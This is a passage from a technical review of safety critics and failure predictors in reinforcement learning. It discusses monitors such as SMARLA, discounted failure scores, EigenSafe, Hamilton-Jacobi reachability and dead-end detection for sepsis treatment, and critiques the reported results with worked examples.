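| Missed failures | Flat | 8.0% | 16.8% |
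| Missed failures | Uneven | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| False alarms | Flat | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| False alarms | Uneven | 6.1% | 1.3% |

The critic warned earlier and missed fewer failures than the other predictor, but it raised more than four times as many false alarms. When each predictor controlled a safety filter, the two did about equally well against errors in the motor commands, but the critic did better against pushes.

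The comparison favours the critic in one respect, because Meng and colleagues had already shown that a later boundary gives the shortest lead time. A SafeFall-style predictor with a 400 ms boundary might have closed much of the gap. The error rates also call for caution, because Ju and colleagues report an accuracy of about 62% for both predictors on flat ground, while the error rates in the table imply more than 80%. They calculated both measures from the last five steps only, so the choice of steps does not explain the mismatch.

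### A monitor that uses only action values

The predictors for walking robots take the robot's own measurements as input. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that needs only the agent's action values, so it can work as easily with an agent that takes camera images as input as with one that takes four numbers.

SMARLA first groups similar states by dividing each action value by a bucket size d and rounding up. With d = 5 and two actions, a state with action values of 12 and 18 and a state with values of 14 and 16 both fall into buckets 3 and 4, so they become one abstract state. In Cart-Pole, this reduced 424,962 recorded states to 1,659 abstract ones. The buckets must be small enough to separate dangerous states from harmless ones, but large enough that each abstract state has enough examples to learn from.

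SMARLA then turns each episode into a list of ones and zeros that records which abstract states the agent visited, but not in what order. Each episode as a whole is labelled safe or unsafe, so there is no horizon. A random forest learns to predict this label. It averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. While the agent runs, SMARLA updates the list after every step and recalculates the probability of failure.

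It also calculates a confidence interval from the disagreement between the trees:

average ± 1.96 × (standard deviation / √number of trees).

The alarm can sound when the upper end of the interval reaches 50%, when the average does, or only when the lower end does. If 100 trees give an average of 46% with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the interval runs from about 40% to 52%, so the alarm would sound only under the first rule. According to Zolfagharian and colleagues, the true probability has a 97.5% chance of being below the upper end. But the interval measures the stability of the forest's average rather than its accuracy, because adding more trees narrows the interval without adding any information about failures.

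They tested SMARLA on three tasks, with 1,000 new episodes each. In Cart-Pole, a failure meant that the cart moved too far from the centre. In Mountain-Car, a weak car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley, and crossing the left border counted as a failure. In the highway task, it was a collision with another vehicle. These are the results with the upper-end rule:

| | Cart-Pole | Mountain-Car | Highway |
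|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe episodes in training | 215 of 2,200 | 279 of 2,200 | 222 of 4,000 |
| Failures predicted | 99 of 99 | 132 of 132 | 40 of 59 |
| False alarms | 11 (1%) | 2 (0.2%) | 46 (4.8%) |
| Average step of the alarm | 41 | 21 | 4 |
| Average steps left before failure | 104 | 74 | 3 |

The lower-end rule removed all 11 false alarms in Cart-Pole but delayed the average alarm from step 41 to step 57. In Mountain-Car it removed one of two false alarms and delayed the alarm from step 21 to step 44. On the highway it left 38 false alarms.

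The perfect scores come from the two easier tasks, Cart-Pole and Mountain-Car. Their standard versions have no randomness after the start, and SMARLA assumes a policy that always takes the same action in the same state. The starting state therefore probably determines whether the episode will fail, which makes early prediction much easier. In the highway task, where other vehicles can come into view later, SMARLA missed almost a third of the collisions, and more than half of its alarms were false.

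Overall accuracy doesn't show this weakness because most of the weight goes to the safe episodes. Zolfagharian and colleagues report average precision and recall of 97% on the highway from step 15, but a score that weights safe and unsafe episodes equally was 85%. SMARLA missed 19 collisions and raised 46 false alarms, so it was wrong about 65 of the 1,000 episodes, while a monitor that never raised an alarm would have been wrong about 59.

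The SMARLA paper also reports results from counting how often the agent visited each abstract state. This raised the equal-weight score to 92% by step 20, but false alarms rose from 46 to 67. SMARLA works only for agents that choose from a fixed list of actions and estimate a value for each.

### When failures become rare

The highway result is a mild case of class imbalance, in which one label is much more common than the other. Suppose a policy fails once in 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. With a horizon of 25 steps, only 25 of the 10 million states get the failure label. A classifier that labels every state safe would be almost perfectly accurate but would detect no failures.

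Separate buffers keep the rare examples in the training batches, but they distort the predicted probabilities. Suppose 2% of recorded states are unsafe and engineers raise this to 80% in the training batches, the share Ju and colleagues use. The odds of an unsafe label rise from 2:98 to 80:20, a factor of 196. A state with a true failure risk of 1% then gets a predicted risk of about 66%. If engineers know the original proportion, they can correct this by dividing the predicted odds by 196. Without a correction, the output may still rank states by danger, but it overstates the probability of failure.

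Researchers can also get examples by causing failures on purpose, as Meng and colleagues did with pushes and trips. The predictor then learns from falls that follow those disturbances, and falls with other causes may have different warning signs.

### Labels from another policy

A label records what happened under the policy in use at the time. Early in training, a walking robot may fall after every small stumble, so the states after a stumble get unsafe labels. A later policy may recover easily, but the old labels remain in the unsafe buffer and can cause false alarms. Discarding old failures would bring back the forgetting the buffer was meant to prevent.

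Meng and colleagues saw this dependence when they switched to a controller with a different walking style. The protective policy still worked without further training, but they had to retrain the fall predictor. Lipton and colleagues' theoretical error bound also includes a term that grows with the difference between the states visited by successive policies.

A safety filter changes the labels too. If it helps the robot recover from a stumble, the episode continues and the state before the stumble gets a safe label. The critic then learns that the state is safe with the filter on, but the state may be dangerous without it. Zhang and Guo's rule of stopping risky trajectories early causes a different problem, because the data then don't show whether those trajectories would have failed.

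### Labels far from the failure

The further a state is from the failure, the less informative its label is. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes four ways to label failed episodes for robot policies that act on images and written instructions. Engineers can mark as failing every step up to the start of the failure, only a short window before the failure starts, everything from that window to the end of the episode, or the whole episode. Marking the whole episode, as SMARLA does, avoids the need to find when the failure began, but it also marks ordinary early states as failing.

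*ReAP* (2026) instead uses a target that rises in a straight line from 0 at the start of a failed episode to 1 at the end, and stays at 0 in successful ones. Nobody has to find the start of the failure with this target either, and early states are labeled as less risky. But a state halfway through a failed episode gets 0.5 whether the robot made its mistake in the first second or the last.

Even a well-chosen label comes from a single outcome. If a robot falls one time in ten after reaching a certain state, about nine in ten recordings of that state are labeled safe and the rest unsafe, so the classifier needs many similar recordings to learn that the risk is 10%. A longer horizon makes the warning more useful, but it also makes the labels noisier because it leaves more time for chance events between the state and the outcome. Recursive estimation reduces this noise by learning from the prediction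 one step later instead of waiting for the outcome.

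## Estimating failure probability from single steps

A system that fails within the next H steps either fails on the very next step, or survives that step and fails within the H − 1 steps after it. The probabilities of the two cases add up:

p(s, H) = P(fail | s) + Σ P(s′ | s) × p(s′, H − 1)

Here p(s, H) is the probability of failing within H steps of state s. P(fail | s) is the probability that the next step ends in the failure set, and the sum runs over every next state s′ outside it. The calculation starts from p(s, 0) = 0, since there is no risk with no steps left, and works up to larger H. The step probabilities assume that the system keeps to its current policy. Replacing the policy's action with the best available one would give a different recursion, which would calculate whether failure can still be avoided.

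### A chain with three states

Suppose a machine is normal, drifting or failed. From normal, it stays normal with probability 0.98 and starts drifting with probability 0.02. From drifting, it recovers with probability 0.7, keeps drifting with probability 0.2 and fails with probability 0.1. Within two steps, the probability of failure is 0.12 from drifting and 0.002 from normal. The three-step figures follow from these:

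drifting: 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.12 + 0.7 × 0.002 = 0.1254

normal: 0.98 × 0.002 + 0.02 × 0.12 = 0.00436

| Steps ahead | Failure probability from normal | Failure probability from drifting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.00436 | 0.1254 |
| 100 | 0.215 | 0.311 |
| 1,000 | 0.913 | 0.924 |
| No limit | 1 | 1 |

Over three steps, drifting is about 29 times as dangerous as normal. Over 1,000 steps the two states look almost the same.

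### Learning from one transition at a time

Engineers seldom know the step probabilities, so a safety critic has to learn from recorded transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state, s′. In temporal-difference learning, the critic computes a target for each transition. The target is 1 if s′ is in the failure set, and otherwise it is the critic's own estimate of p(s′, H − 1). The critic then moves its estimate for the first state a small part of the way towards the target.

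Suppose the critic's current estimate of the three-step risk from drifting is 0.10, and each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way to the target. If the machine fails, the target is 1 and the estimate rises to 0.19. If it keeps drifting, the target is 0.12 and the estimate rises to 0.102. If it recovers, the target is 0.002 and the estimate falls to about 0.090. Over many transitions, the targets average 0.1254, which is the correct risk, so the estimate settles around that value.

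The critic can learn from each transition before the episode ends. It can also combine recordings, for example one in which the machine went from normal to drifting and another in which a drifting machine failed. Its targets are less noisy than horizon labels. Estimating the three-step risk from normal with a standard error of 10% takes about 23,000 horizon labels, but only about 1,400 transitions if the two-step estimates are already accurate. For drifting, the number needed falls by only about a fifth, because most of its failures within three steps happen on the first step.

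Old transitions also stay useful after engineers retrain the policy. The result of an action in a given state depends on the machine and its surroundings, so a critic that scores state-action pairs can reuse the transition with the new policy's action in the next state. Engineers can't update a horizon label this way.

However, an error in one state's estimate spreads to the estimates for the states that lead to it. If the critic estimates the two-step risk from the drifting state at 0.06 instead of 0.12, its three-step estimate for the normal state settles at 0.00316 instead of 0.00436, no matter how many transitions out of the normal state it is trained on.

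### Dropping the horizon

A critic with a horizon of 25 steps needs a separate estimate for each number of steps remaining. Dropping the horizon is simpler because the critic then stores only one failure probability per state, but in the chain that probability is 1 for both states. *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is typical. Unless some policy can keep the system safe with certainty, its probability of surviving forever is usually zero from every state. The problem doesn't arise if each run has a natural end, such as a car reaching its destination, because the run can then finish without a failure.

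The usual fix is to multiply each target by a discount factor γ, so a failure T steps away counts as γᵀ. This gives the two states in the chain different scores again. With γ = 0.99, drifting scores 0.29 and normal scores 0.19, and with γ = 0.95, they score 0.15 and 0.04.

With discounting, the score is no longer the probability of failure. A failure that is certain to happen in 50 steps scores 0.605 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 0.077 at 0.95, so with the lower factor an alarm set to sound at 0.1 would not go off. An operator also can't tell what a given score means. At a factor of 0.99, a score of 0.3 could stand for a 30% chance of failing immediately or for a certain failure 120 steps away. The score at that factor is the failure probability of an imaginary machine that has a 1% chance of shutting down harmlessly before every step. Even a perfectly trained critic would therefore be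 poorly calibrated for the real machine, meaning that its predicted probabilities would not match the observed frequencies of failure.

### Dividing the discount out again

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, try to undo this shrinkage. Their robots have to reach a goal without entering an unsafe state, so the method estimates the probability of success instead of failure, but discounting shrinks that estimate too. If a policy succeeds 90% of the time and always takes 200 steps, a discount factor of 0.99 reduces the estimated probability of success from 0.9 to about 0.12.

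The compensation factor is the average of γᵀ over successful runs only, where T is the number of steps to the goal. In this example it is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 0.134, and dividing 0.12 by it recovers 0.9. A separate network learns the factor from runs in which the robot reaches the goal safely. The training target for each state in such a run is γ raised to the number of steps remaining. The factor has no one-step recursion, so these targets can be computed only after a run ends.

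Pan and colleagues found that on FrozenLake, a small grid game, the corrected estimates were much closer to the true probability than the uncorrected ones. The division is exact there in principle, because only successes contribute to the score. Their recursion for simulated robots also counts unsafe states, with the opposite sign, so the division is only approximate. Dividing also loses the guarantee that the score is a lower bound on the probability of success. In the robot tasks, the correction reduced energy use and similar penalties while keeping the success rate high.

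The robots needed the more complicated recursion because information spreads slowly in the simple one. A state's score stays at zero until repeated updates have carried the effect of a success back to it from the goal, one step at a time. Pan and colleagues added a signal that can vary between states far from the goal. With equal training and the compensation factor in both versions, a simulated hopping robot reached its goal in 94% of runs with the added signal and 32% without it.

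The same division would not help with the three-state chain, because removing the discount entirely restores the probability of ever failing, which is 1 from both states.

### Survival that shrinks at a constant rate

Jang and colleagues avoid choosing either a horizon or a discount factor. They look at how fast the probability of survival falls. After the first few steps, the chain's survival probability shrinks by a factor of about 0.9976 per step, wherever the machine started. The starting state affects only the level. A machine that starts out drifting has about 0.88 times the chance of still running that a normal one has, whether after 100 steps or after 1,000. In general, for large t,

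survival for t steps from state s ≈ c × w(s) × ρᵗ

where ρ is the shrinkage factor, w(s) is the weight of the state and c is a constant. In linear algebra, ρ and w are the dominant eigenvalue and eigenfunction of the one-step survival recursion, which is where the name EigenSafe comes from.

A simple repeated calculation finds both. It starts with a weight of 1 for normal and drifting and 0 for failed. Each round replaces every weight with the average weight of the next state, then divides the results by the largest one so that the largest weight is 1 again. Drifting's weight goes from 1 to 0.9, then 0.882, then 0.878, and the divisor approaches 0.9976. EigenSafe trains a neural network to do the same from single transitions. Its loss penalises any difference between the weight of the next state-action pair and ρ times the weight of the current one. A second penalty keeps the largest weight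 near 1, because all-zero weights would also satisfy the equation.

The factor ρ measures how safe the policy is as a whole. When ρ is 0.9976, a machine that has been running for a while has about a 1 in 409 chance of failing on each step. The weights rank states under one policy, but they can't be compared between policies, because each policy has its own ρ and its own scale. The theory also assumes that the system can get from any safe state to any other before it fails. This assumption doesn't hold for a car that can no longer stop before hitting the wall.

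In four simulated tasks, Jang and colleagues trained policies to earn reward while keeping ρ close to 1. In one task, a hopping robot had to keep its torso above a set height, and in another, a four-legged robot had to balance a ball on a plate. They report, in charts, a better balance between reward and time to failure than with an ordinary learning method or two safety methods.

They also had a real robot arm pick up a bowl of almonds and pour them into a pan without spilling any or hitting anything. They trained the critic on 150 successful demonstrations and 203 failed ones, and trained a policy to imitate the demonstrations. At each step the policy proposed 50 actions, and the arm took the one with the tenth-highest safety score. Over 20 trials, choosing actions this way was safer and more successful than imitation alone, even when the imitating policy had seen only the successful demonstrations.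 Taking the action with the highest score worked less well, which they attribute to actions unlike those in the data. In one run without this selection, the score fell when the arm got a poor grip on the bowl, some time before the almonds spilled.

These experiments test only whether the scores lead to safer actions, which is a weaker claim than the theory makes. The critic for the almond task learned the survival rate of the demonstrations, so even a perfect ρ would not have predicted how often the arm would spill when its actions were filtered. Jang and colleagues also warn that the critic can overestimate safety while the policy is still changing, and that it may confuse safe regions with regions where it has little data.

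### Recordings that stop at the failure

The way a method samples its data can also hide failures. In *Arrive and Survive*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) found such a bias in contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains robots to reach goals. The method trains a network to distinguish states that the robot later reached from states in other recordings. It picks the later states at random from the same recording, favouring near ones. If the recording ends after 10 steps because the robot fell, the method picks from those 10 as though they were the robot's whole future. A robot that reaches the goal and then falls over therefore looks as good as one that reaches it and stays upright.

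The standard method loses the survival mass, which is the probability that a randomly chosen future step comes before failure. For a recording with L steps left before a failure, the survival mass is 1 − γᴸ. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, this is 0.096 for 10 steps and 0.993 for 500. The standard method rescales both values to 1, which inflates the short recording's value more than tenfold. Apart from one step's discount, the survival mass and the discounted failure score described above add up to one.

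Li and colleagues' method, Safe-CRL, makes two corrections. It multiplies each example's training loss by 1 − γᴸ, so recordings that end quickly count for less. It also trains a small network to estimate the survival mass of each state and action, and adds the logarithm of that estimate to the action's score. Because the score is a logarithm, this is equivalent to multiplying the quantity inside that logarithm by the survival mass. If two actions are otherwise equal but have survival masses of 0.9 and 0.3, the first scores about 1.1 higher.

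They tested this on 12 simulated tasks with a limit of 1,000 steps per episode, after making the ground slippery and weakening the humanoid robot's joints so that falls were more common. These are four of the results, averaged over five training runs, with the standard method first and Safe-CRL second:

| Task | Steps survived | Steps spent at the goal | Episodes that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
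| Ant Goal | 422 → 911 | 277 → 684 | 87.2% → 81.0% |
| Ant Cross Maze | 426 → 785 | 216 → 314 | 56.1% → 46.0% |
| Humanoid Goal | 146 → 386 | 22 → 266 | 60.9% → 78.5% |
| Humanoid Big Pitfall | 112 → 647 | 8 → 474 | 30.8% → 66.7% |

Robots survived longer on average in all 12 tasks, but they reached the goal less often in five of them. Most of the benefit came from the change to the action score. In a smaller test on Humanoid Goal, that change alone raised survival from 114 to 397 steps, while reweighting the examples alone raised it to 146. Safe-CRL was compared with two methods that weren't designed for safety, so the results don't show how it compares with other safety critics.

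Li and colleagues also compared two ways of learning the survival mass. Safe-CRL normally draws a random number of steps and checks in the recording whether the robot had failed by then. The alternative, temporal-difference learning from single transitions, did much worse on Car Goal and Humanoid Goal, and about as well on some of the ant tasks. Learning from single transitions has a large theoretical advantage in the three-state chain, but that calculation assumes accurate estimates for the later states. A neural network doesn't have these early in training, which may explain the poor results.

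### Actions that last several steps

A critic's horizon can also be the length of the action it evaluates. In reinforcement learning, an option is a course of action that lasts several steps, such as driving to the next junction. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to estimate the probability that a whole option will be safe. The critic learns this probability from single transitions, working backwards. Suppose an option takes three steps with safety probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90. The probability of staying safe until the option ends is 0.90 from the last step, 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 from the second, and 0.99 × 0.855 = 0.846 from the first. If every option ends within a fixed number of steps, this recursion has exactly one solution and needs no discount.

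The engineers write rules that define the safety of each step, for example that moving into a square with a pedestrian is unsafe. The safety filter then multiplies the policy's probability of choosing each option by the option's estimated safety, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the policy would choose option A 60% of the time and B 40%, and their safety estimates are 0.2 and 0.9. After filtering, it chooses A 25% of the time and B 75%. A dangerous option becomes less likely but remains possible unless its estimated safety is zero.

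Ascari and colleagues tested the filter in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid, with four options that each lead to the next junction in one direction. On the larger map, a military zone was always off limits, and pedestrians blocked the shortest route in half of the episodes. They trained each method in ten runs of 500,000 steps. When the critic learned alongside the policy, the filter led to 87% fewer violations than the same options with no safety method, and 83% fewer than a Lagrangian method, which adjusts the penalty for violations during training. No other alternative consistently reached the goal. A filter that checked only the next step also had few violations, but its policy never learned to complete the route.

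On a smaller map, the agent had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous move, so it could slide into pedestrians if it turned too late. Here the one-step filter did learn the route, and the option filter had 75% fewer violations. Training the critic in advance on separately collected transitions raised the reduction to 98%, but 75% is the fairer figure because it didn't rely on that extra data. In all these tests the rules were correct and the sensors had no noise.

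Ascari and colleagues contrast their critic with the one in *Learning to be Safe*, which scores single actions on the assumption that an unsafe event ends the episode. They argue that this assumption is unrealistic, since a car can bump into another and keep driving. But their own test episodes also ended at the first violation, so the experiments don't test the advantage of dropping it.

An option's safety doesn't depend on what the policy chooses afterwards, so the critic stays valid when the policy changes. For the same reason, the critic doesn't account for anything that happens after the option ends. An option that brings a car safely to a junction gets a perfect score even if every road out of the junction leads to a crash.

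## Finding states from which failure can no longer be avoided

The recursions so far estimate how often a system fails if it keeps following its current policy. Control engineers use a related calculation, called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, to determine whether the system could still avoid failure by taking the best possible actions. It is named after the differential equation it solves in continuous time.

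The calculation starts from a margin function l(s), which is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it. The value V(s) is the smallest margin the system will have from state s onwards if it takes the best possible actions. This is the same quantity as the braking car's safety value, so a negative value means the state is unrecoverable. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) surveys the field with the signs reversed, so that positive values mean failure.

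### Deep water before a sandbank

Suppose a boat comes to a fork in a river, and the margin is the depth of water under its hull. At the fork it has 3 m. The main channel has 4 m all the way. The side channel has 2 m, but the current there is too strong to turn back, and the channel ends at a sandbank where the water is 1 m too shallow. The values follow from a rule that works backwards from the outcome:

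V(s) = min{l(s), max V(s′)}

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the available actions. The sandbank has a value of −1. The side channel has a value of min{2, −1} = −1, which means the boat is already certain to run aground there, although it still floats with 2 m to spare. The main channel has a value of 4, so the fork has a value of min{3, max{4, −1}} = 3.

This rule takes a minimum, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards. If the boat received its margin as a reward at every step, ten steps in the side channel and one on the sandbank would total 19, and the grounding would barely affect the sum. With a minimum, the worst step alone determines the value, however good the rest of the trip is.

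### Why the equation has a discount

The version that learning systems use has a discount factor γ:

V(s) = (1 − γ) × l(s) + γ × min{l(s), max V(s′)}

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) credits the discounted rule to a 2019 paper by Fisac and colleagues. The first term mixes in a little of the present margin, and the second is the original rule multiplied by γ. As with the discounted failure score, the discount acts like a chance of 1 − γ that the trip ends at this step, in which case the boat's score is the depth it has now.

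Without the discount, a safety critic may never correct a wrong estimate. Every stretch of the main channel looks the same, so the original rule there becomes V = min{4, V}. The correct value of 4 satisfies this equation, but so does −1, so a critic that starts at −1 stays there. With γ = 0.9, the only solution is 4. An estimate of −1 rises to −0.5 after one update, −0.05 after two and 0.36 after three. Rao and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, each round of updates shrinks the difference between any two sets of estimates to at most γ times its previous size. Mathematicians call such an update a contraction, and repeating it leads to the same answer from every starting point.

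The discount also distorts the boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable states. When the boat is in the side channel, n steps before the sandbank, the discounted value is 2 − 3γⁿ. Whatever n is, the boat can no longer avoid the sandbank, but the value is negative only when γⁿ is above two thirds.

| Discount factor | Farthest point at which the value is negative | Updates needed to raise the main channel's estimate from 0 to at least 2 |
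|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 steps before grounding | 7 |
| 0.99 | 40 steps | 69 |
| 0.999 | 405 steps | 693 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, a boat 50 steps from the sandbank has a value of about +0.19, so it looks safe. A higher factor moves the boundary closer to its true position but slows learning.

### Keeping the boundary exact

El-Hajj and her co-authors have proposed a different way to discount. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, argue that earlier methods either had a contraction or kept the exact boundary, but did not combine the two in a rule that a learning system can apply step by step. Their method multiplies the future margin itself by the discount. For a system that has to avoid failure, with one step at a time, the rule becomes

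V(s) = min{l(s), γ × max V(s′)}

Multiplying a number by a positive factor never changes its sign, so the boat's value now stays negative at any distance from the sandbank. At 50 steps, with γ = 0.99, it is −0.61. El-Hajj and colleagues prove that this rule is also a contraction. They write that a related formulation, which uses a cost accumulated along the trajectory instead of the worst margin, preserves the boundary too.

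They tested the rule on two small systems. The first was a mass that can accelerate in either direction along a line and has to reach a target. The learned values closely matched a conventional numerical solution, but the mass can reach the target from anywhere if it has unlimited time, so there was no boundary to check. The second was a simple car that steers at a fixed speed of 1 m/s and has to avoid a circular area. For the car, the line where the learned value crosses zero was well aligned with the line from a conventional solver that doesn't use discounting. The paper shows this agreement in plots and gives no error rate.

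These conditions are easy because the systems have two or three state variables, the equations of motion are known, and nothing disturbs the motion. El-Hajj and colleagues also state that they have not proved that training a neural network with their rule leads to the right answer.

The formula puts the boundary in the right place in theory, but the boundary may also be hard to read from a learned function when failure is many seconds away. With no time limit, every safe state has a value of exactly 0, because the discount shrinks positive margins toward 0 as the delay grows. In the experiments, the discount shrank margins by about 63% for each second of delay, so a failure 5 s away counted at only 0.7% of its size. A neural network would have to distinguish that small negative number from 0.

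### Preparing for the worst disturbance

Wind, bumps and other people's actions can also push a system towards failure. The cautious way to include these disturbances is to treat them as an opponent, replacing max V(s′) with max min V(s′). The system chooses its action to raise the value, and the disturbance then takes the worst possible form. In Rao and colleagues' version, the disturbance can depend on the action the system has just chosen.

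Suppose that once in 10,000 trips, a gust blows the boat from the fork into the side channel. The worst-case value of the fork is then −1, the same as in the side channel. A negative value now means only that the system can't rule out failure, not that failure is certain. A safety filter that used this value would keep the boat away from the fork, even though the fork is safe on 9,999 trips in 10,000.

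Engineers get a guarantee that holds for every disturbance within the limits they set, even if they don't know how likely each one is. They have to judge where to set those limits. If the limits are too narrow, a strong gust of wind can exceed them, and the guarantee no longer applies. If they are too wide, few states count as safe. Ganai and colleagues consider it more reasonable in many settings to assume that disturbances are random, but say that combining this assumption with useful guarantees is an open research problem.

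*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the worst-case definition to a car that has to swerve around an obstacle on a slippery road. A swerve can miss the obstacle and still spin the car, so the method combines the gap between the car and the obstacle, both treated as rectangles, with a measure of how close the car is to losing stability. A smooth formula approximates the worse of these two measures. The result is always slightly too pessimistic, so it can count a state as unsafe when both measures are just within their limits.

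One method learns the reachability value from recordings of a real car driven at its limits, then uses it as a cost when training the driving policy. In simulation and on a real vehicle, the policy reached its goal more often and kept larger safety margins than the methods it was compared with. However, the recordings can contain only the disturbances that occurred during the drives, not every disturbance within the set range that the value's definition covers.

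They used recordings because the conventional calculation is too slow for a detailed model of a car. It computes a value for every point on a grid covering the state space. With 100 points per variable, three variables require a million values and six require a trillion. According to Ganai and colleagues, engineers have used the grid method in practice on systems with at most six variables.

Neural networks can handle far more variables. Some of the methods that Ganai and colleagues list take camera images as input. Among the methods that don't, the largest system had 112 variables, mostly from a laser scanner, but no disturbances. The largest system with a worst-case disturbance had 10 variables. A trained network only approximates the value, so its output lacks the guarantee that the exact solution would have.

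Rao and colleagues use the worst-case value to train one policy for both safety and its task. Their rule caps the expected task reward at the safety value, so any reward above it doesn't count. They report near-zero violations on simulated control tasks with adversarial disturbances. Their convergence analysis covers systems with a finite number of states, but their experiments used neural networks.

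### Treatments to avoid in intensive care

Doctors have no equations of motion for a patient's condition, and they can't try treatments at random to find out which are fatal. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) therefore look for unrecoverable states in past records. Their method, Dead-end Discovery, learns which treatments to avoid instead of which one is best. They argue that this needs less data, because records may show that a treatment often ends badly even if they don't show what would have worked better.

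The method learns two value functions. Q_D is learned from a reward of −1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, and Q_R from a reward of +1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Both assume that the patient receives the best possible treatments afterwards. Neither needs a discount, because every stay ends in recovery or death. So −Q_D(s, a) is the lowest achievable probability of death after treatment a in state s, and Q_R(s, a) is the highest achievable probability of recovery. In theory these probabilities add up to one, but each network makes errors, so the method uses Q_R to confirm what Q_D indicates.

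Fatemi and colleagues show that

−Q_D(s, a) = P_D + F_D + M_D

P_D is the probability that the treatment leads to an unrecoverable state, and F_D is the probability that the patient dies immediately. M_D is the probability that the patient dies later through bad luck, despite the best care. Since M_D can't be negative, −Q_D is at least the chance that the treatment kills the patient or makes death unavoidable. A state is unrecoverable exactly when −Q_D is 1 for every treatment.

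Suppose a treatment has a 30% chance of leading to an unrecoverable state and a 5% chance of immediate death. In the remaining 65% of cases, one patient in ten dies even with the best care. Then −Q_D is 0.30 + 0.05 + 0.065 = 0.415. Fatemi and colleagues' safety rule limits the probability of choosing a treatment to 1 + Q_D, which here is 58.5%. This limit is loose, since a policy could still choose the treatment more than half the time.

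The researchers applied the method to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, and covered 19,611 patients, of whom 1,881 died. The records had 44 measurements, averaged over four-hour steps. The 25 treatment options combined five dose levels of intravenous fluid with five of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. "Death" meant the last entry in the record of a patient who died, which could be hours or days before the patient actually died. The researchers tested the networks on 2,942 patients kept out of training.

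A patient's state got a red flag if the median of −Q_D over the 25 treatments was above 0.25 and the median of Q_R was below 0.75. The thresholds for a yellow flag were looser, at 0.15 and 0.85. Using the median limits the effect of a bad estimate for a single treatment, but it doesn't measure what the best treatment could achieve. The threshold of 0.25 is also far below the value of 1 that defines an unrecoverable state. Fatemi and colleagues warn that even a red flag does not prove that a state is a dead end in the mathematical sense.

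### What the flags showed

With the red-flag thresholds, the model identified more than 12% of the treatments given to patients who died as harmful 24 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. It also identified 2.7% of these patients as being in unrecoverable states up to 48 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. Only 0.5% of survivors stayed under a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 32.6% of patients who died.

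Fatemi and colleagues summarise the first result by saying that 12% of treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival. The red flags are not enough to show this. A treatment gets a red flag when the model predicts a high risk of death after it, and in a very ill patient this may be true of all 25 options. Showing that a treatment reduced a patient's chances would require comparing it with an alternative.

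For 151 patients whose first flag came at least 24 hours into the record and at least 16 hours before its end, the treatments given had clearly lower estimated values than the fifth-best of the 25 options. But these estimates came from the same networks that raised the flags.

According to the paper's introduction, deterioration is detected 4 to 8 hours before doctors intervene. In the results, however, the estimated values begin to fall 4 to 8 hours before the first flag, just as doses of fluid and vasopressors rise sharply. By that account, doctors were already responding when the values began to fall. The 4-to-8-hour gap is also only one or two of the four-hour steps in the data.

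### What other treatments would have done

The rise in doses points to a general objection, which is that doctors give stronger treatment to patients who look worse, and they notice things that the records leave out. Suppose 100 patients have the same recorded measurements, but a doctor sees that 50 of them have cold, mottled skin and gives them a high dose. Twenty of these 50 die (40%), compared with five of the 50 patients on a low dose (10%). If 30 of the sicker patients would have died on the low dose, the high dose saved ten lives, but a model trained on the records would advise against it because of its higher death rate.

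Fatemi and colleagues point out that, before the first flag, patients who died and patients who survived had similar values and similar scores for organ failure. They take this as evidence against the view that the two groups were different from the start, but similarity in the recorded data does not rule out differences that the hospital did not record.

The claim that no treatment could have saved a patient is especially hard to support, because it covers treatments that doctors rarely or never gave in that situation. The networks have to extrapolate the effects of those treatments from other patients, and Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that this probably happens. They had not tested the method on another hospital's data or asked clinicians to review its advice, and they leave the causal questions to later work.

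### A more cautious successor

In *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) changed the method so that its networks estimate the whole distribution of outcomes and score each treatment by its CVaR, the average over the worst cases. They also added a training penalty that lowers the estimated value of treatments that are uncommon in the data. The CVaR of a distribution is never above its average, so if the estimates are accurate, the new score still overstates rather than understates the chance of reaching an unrecoverable state.

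In theory, using CVaR triggers a fixed threshold earlier but can't improve the ranking of patients. A patient either dies or recovers, so the exact distribution has only two possible outcomes, and the average over the worst 10% of cases is ten times the probability of death, up to a maximum of 1. A patient with a 3% risk of death scores 0.3, and everyone with a risk of 10% or more scores 1.

Killian and colleagues compared the methods on 6,188 sepsis patients, 836 of whom died, from MIMIC-IV, a later version of the database. The new method raised its first flag 10 hours earlier on average. It was earlier by a similar amount for patients who survived, so some of the gain came from flagging patients more readily.

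They also measured how well each method separated the two groups across all thresholds, using the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation:

| | Average outcome only | Whole distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| With the penalty | 0.77 | 0.79 |

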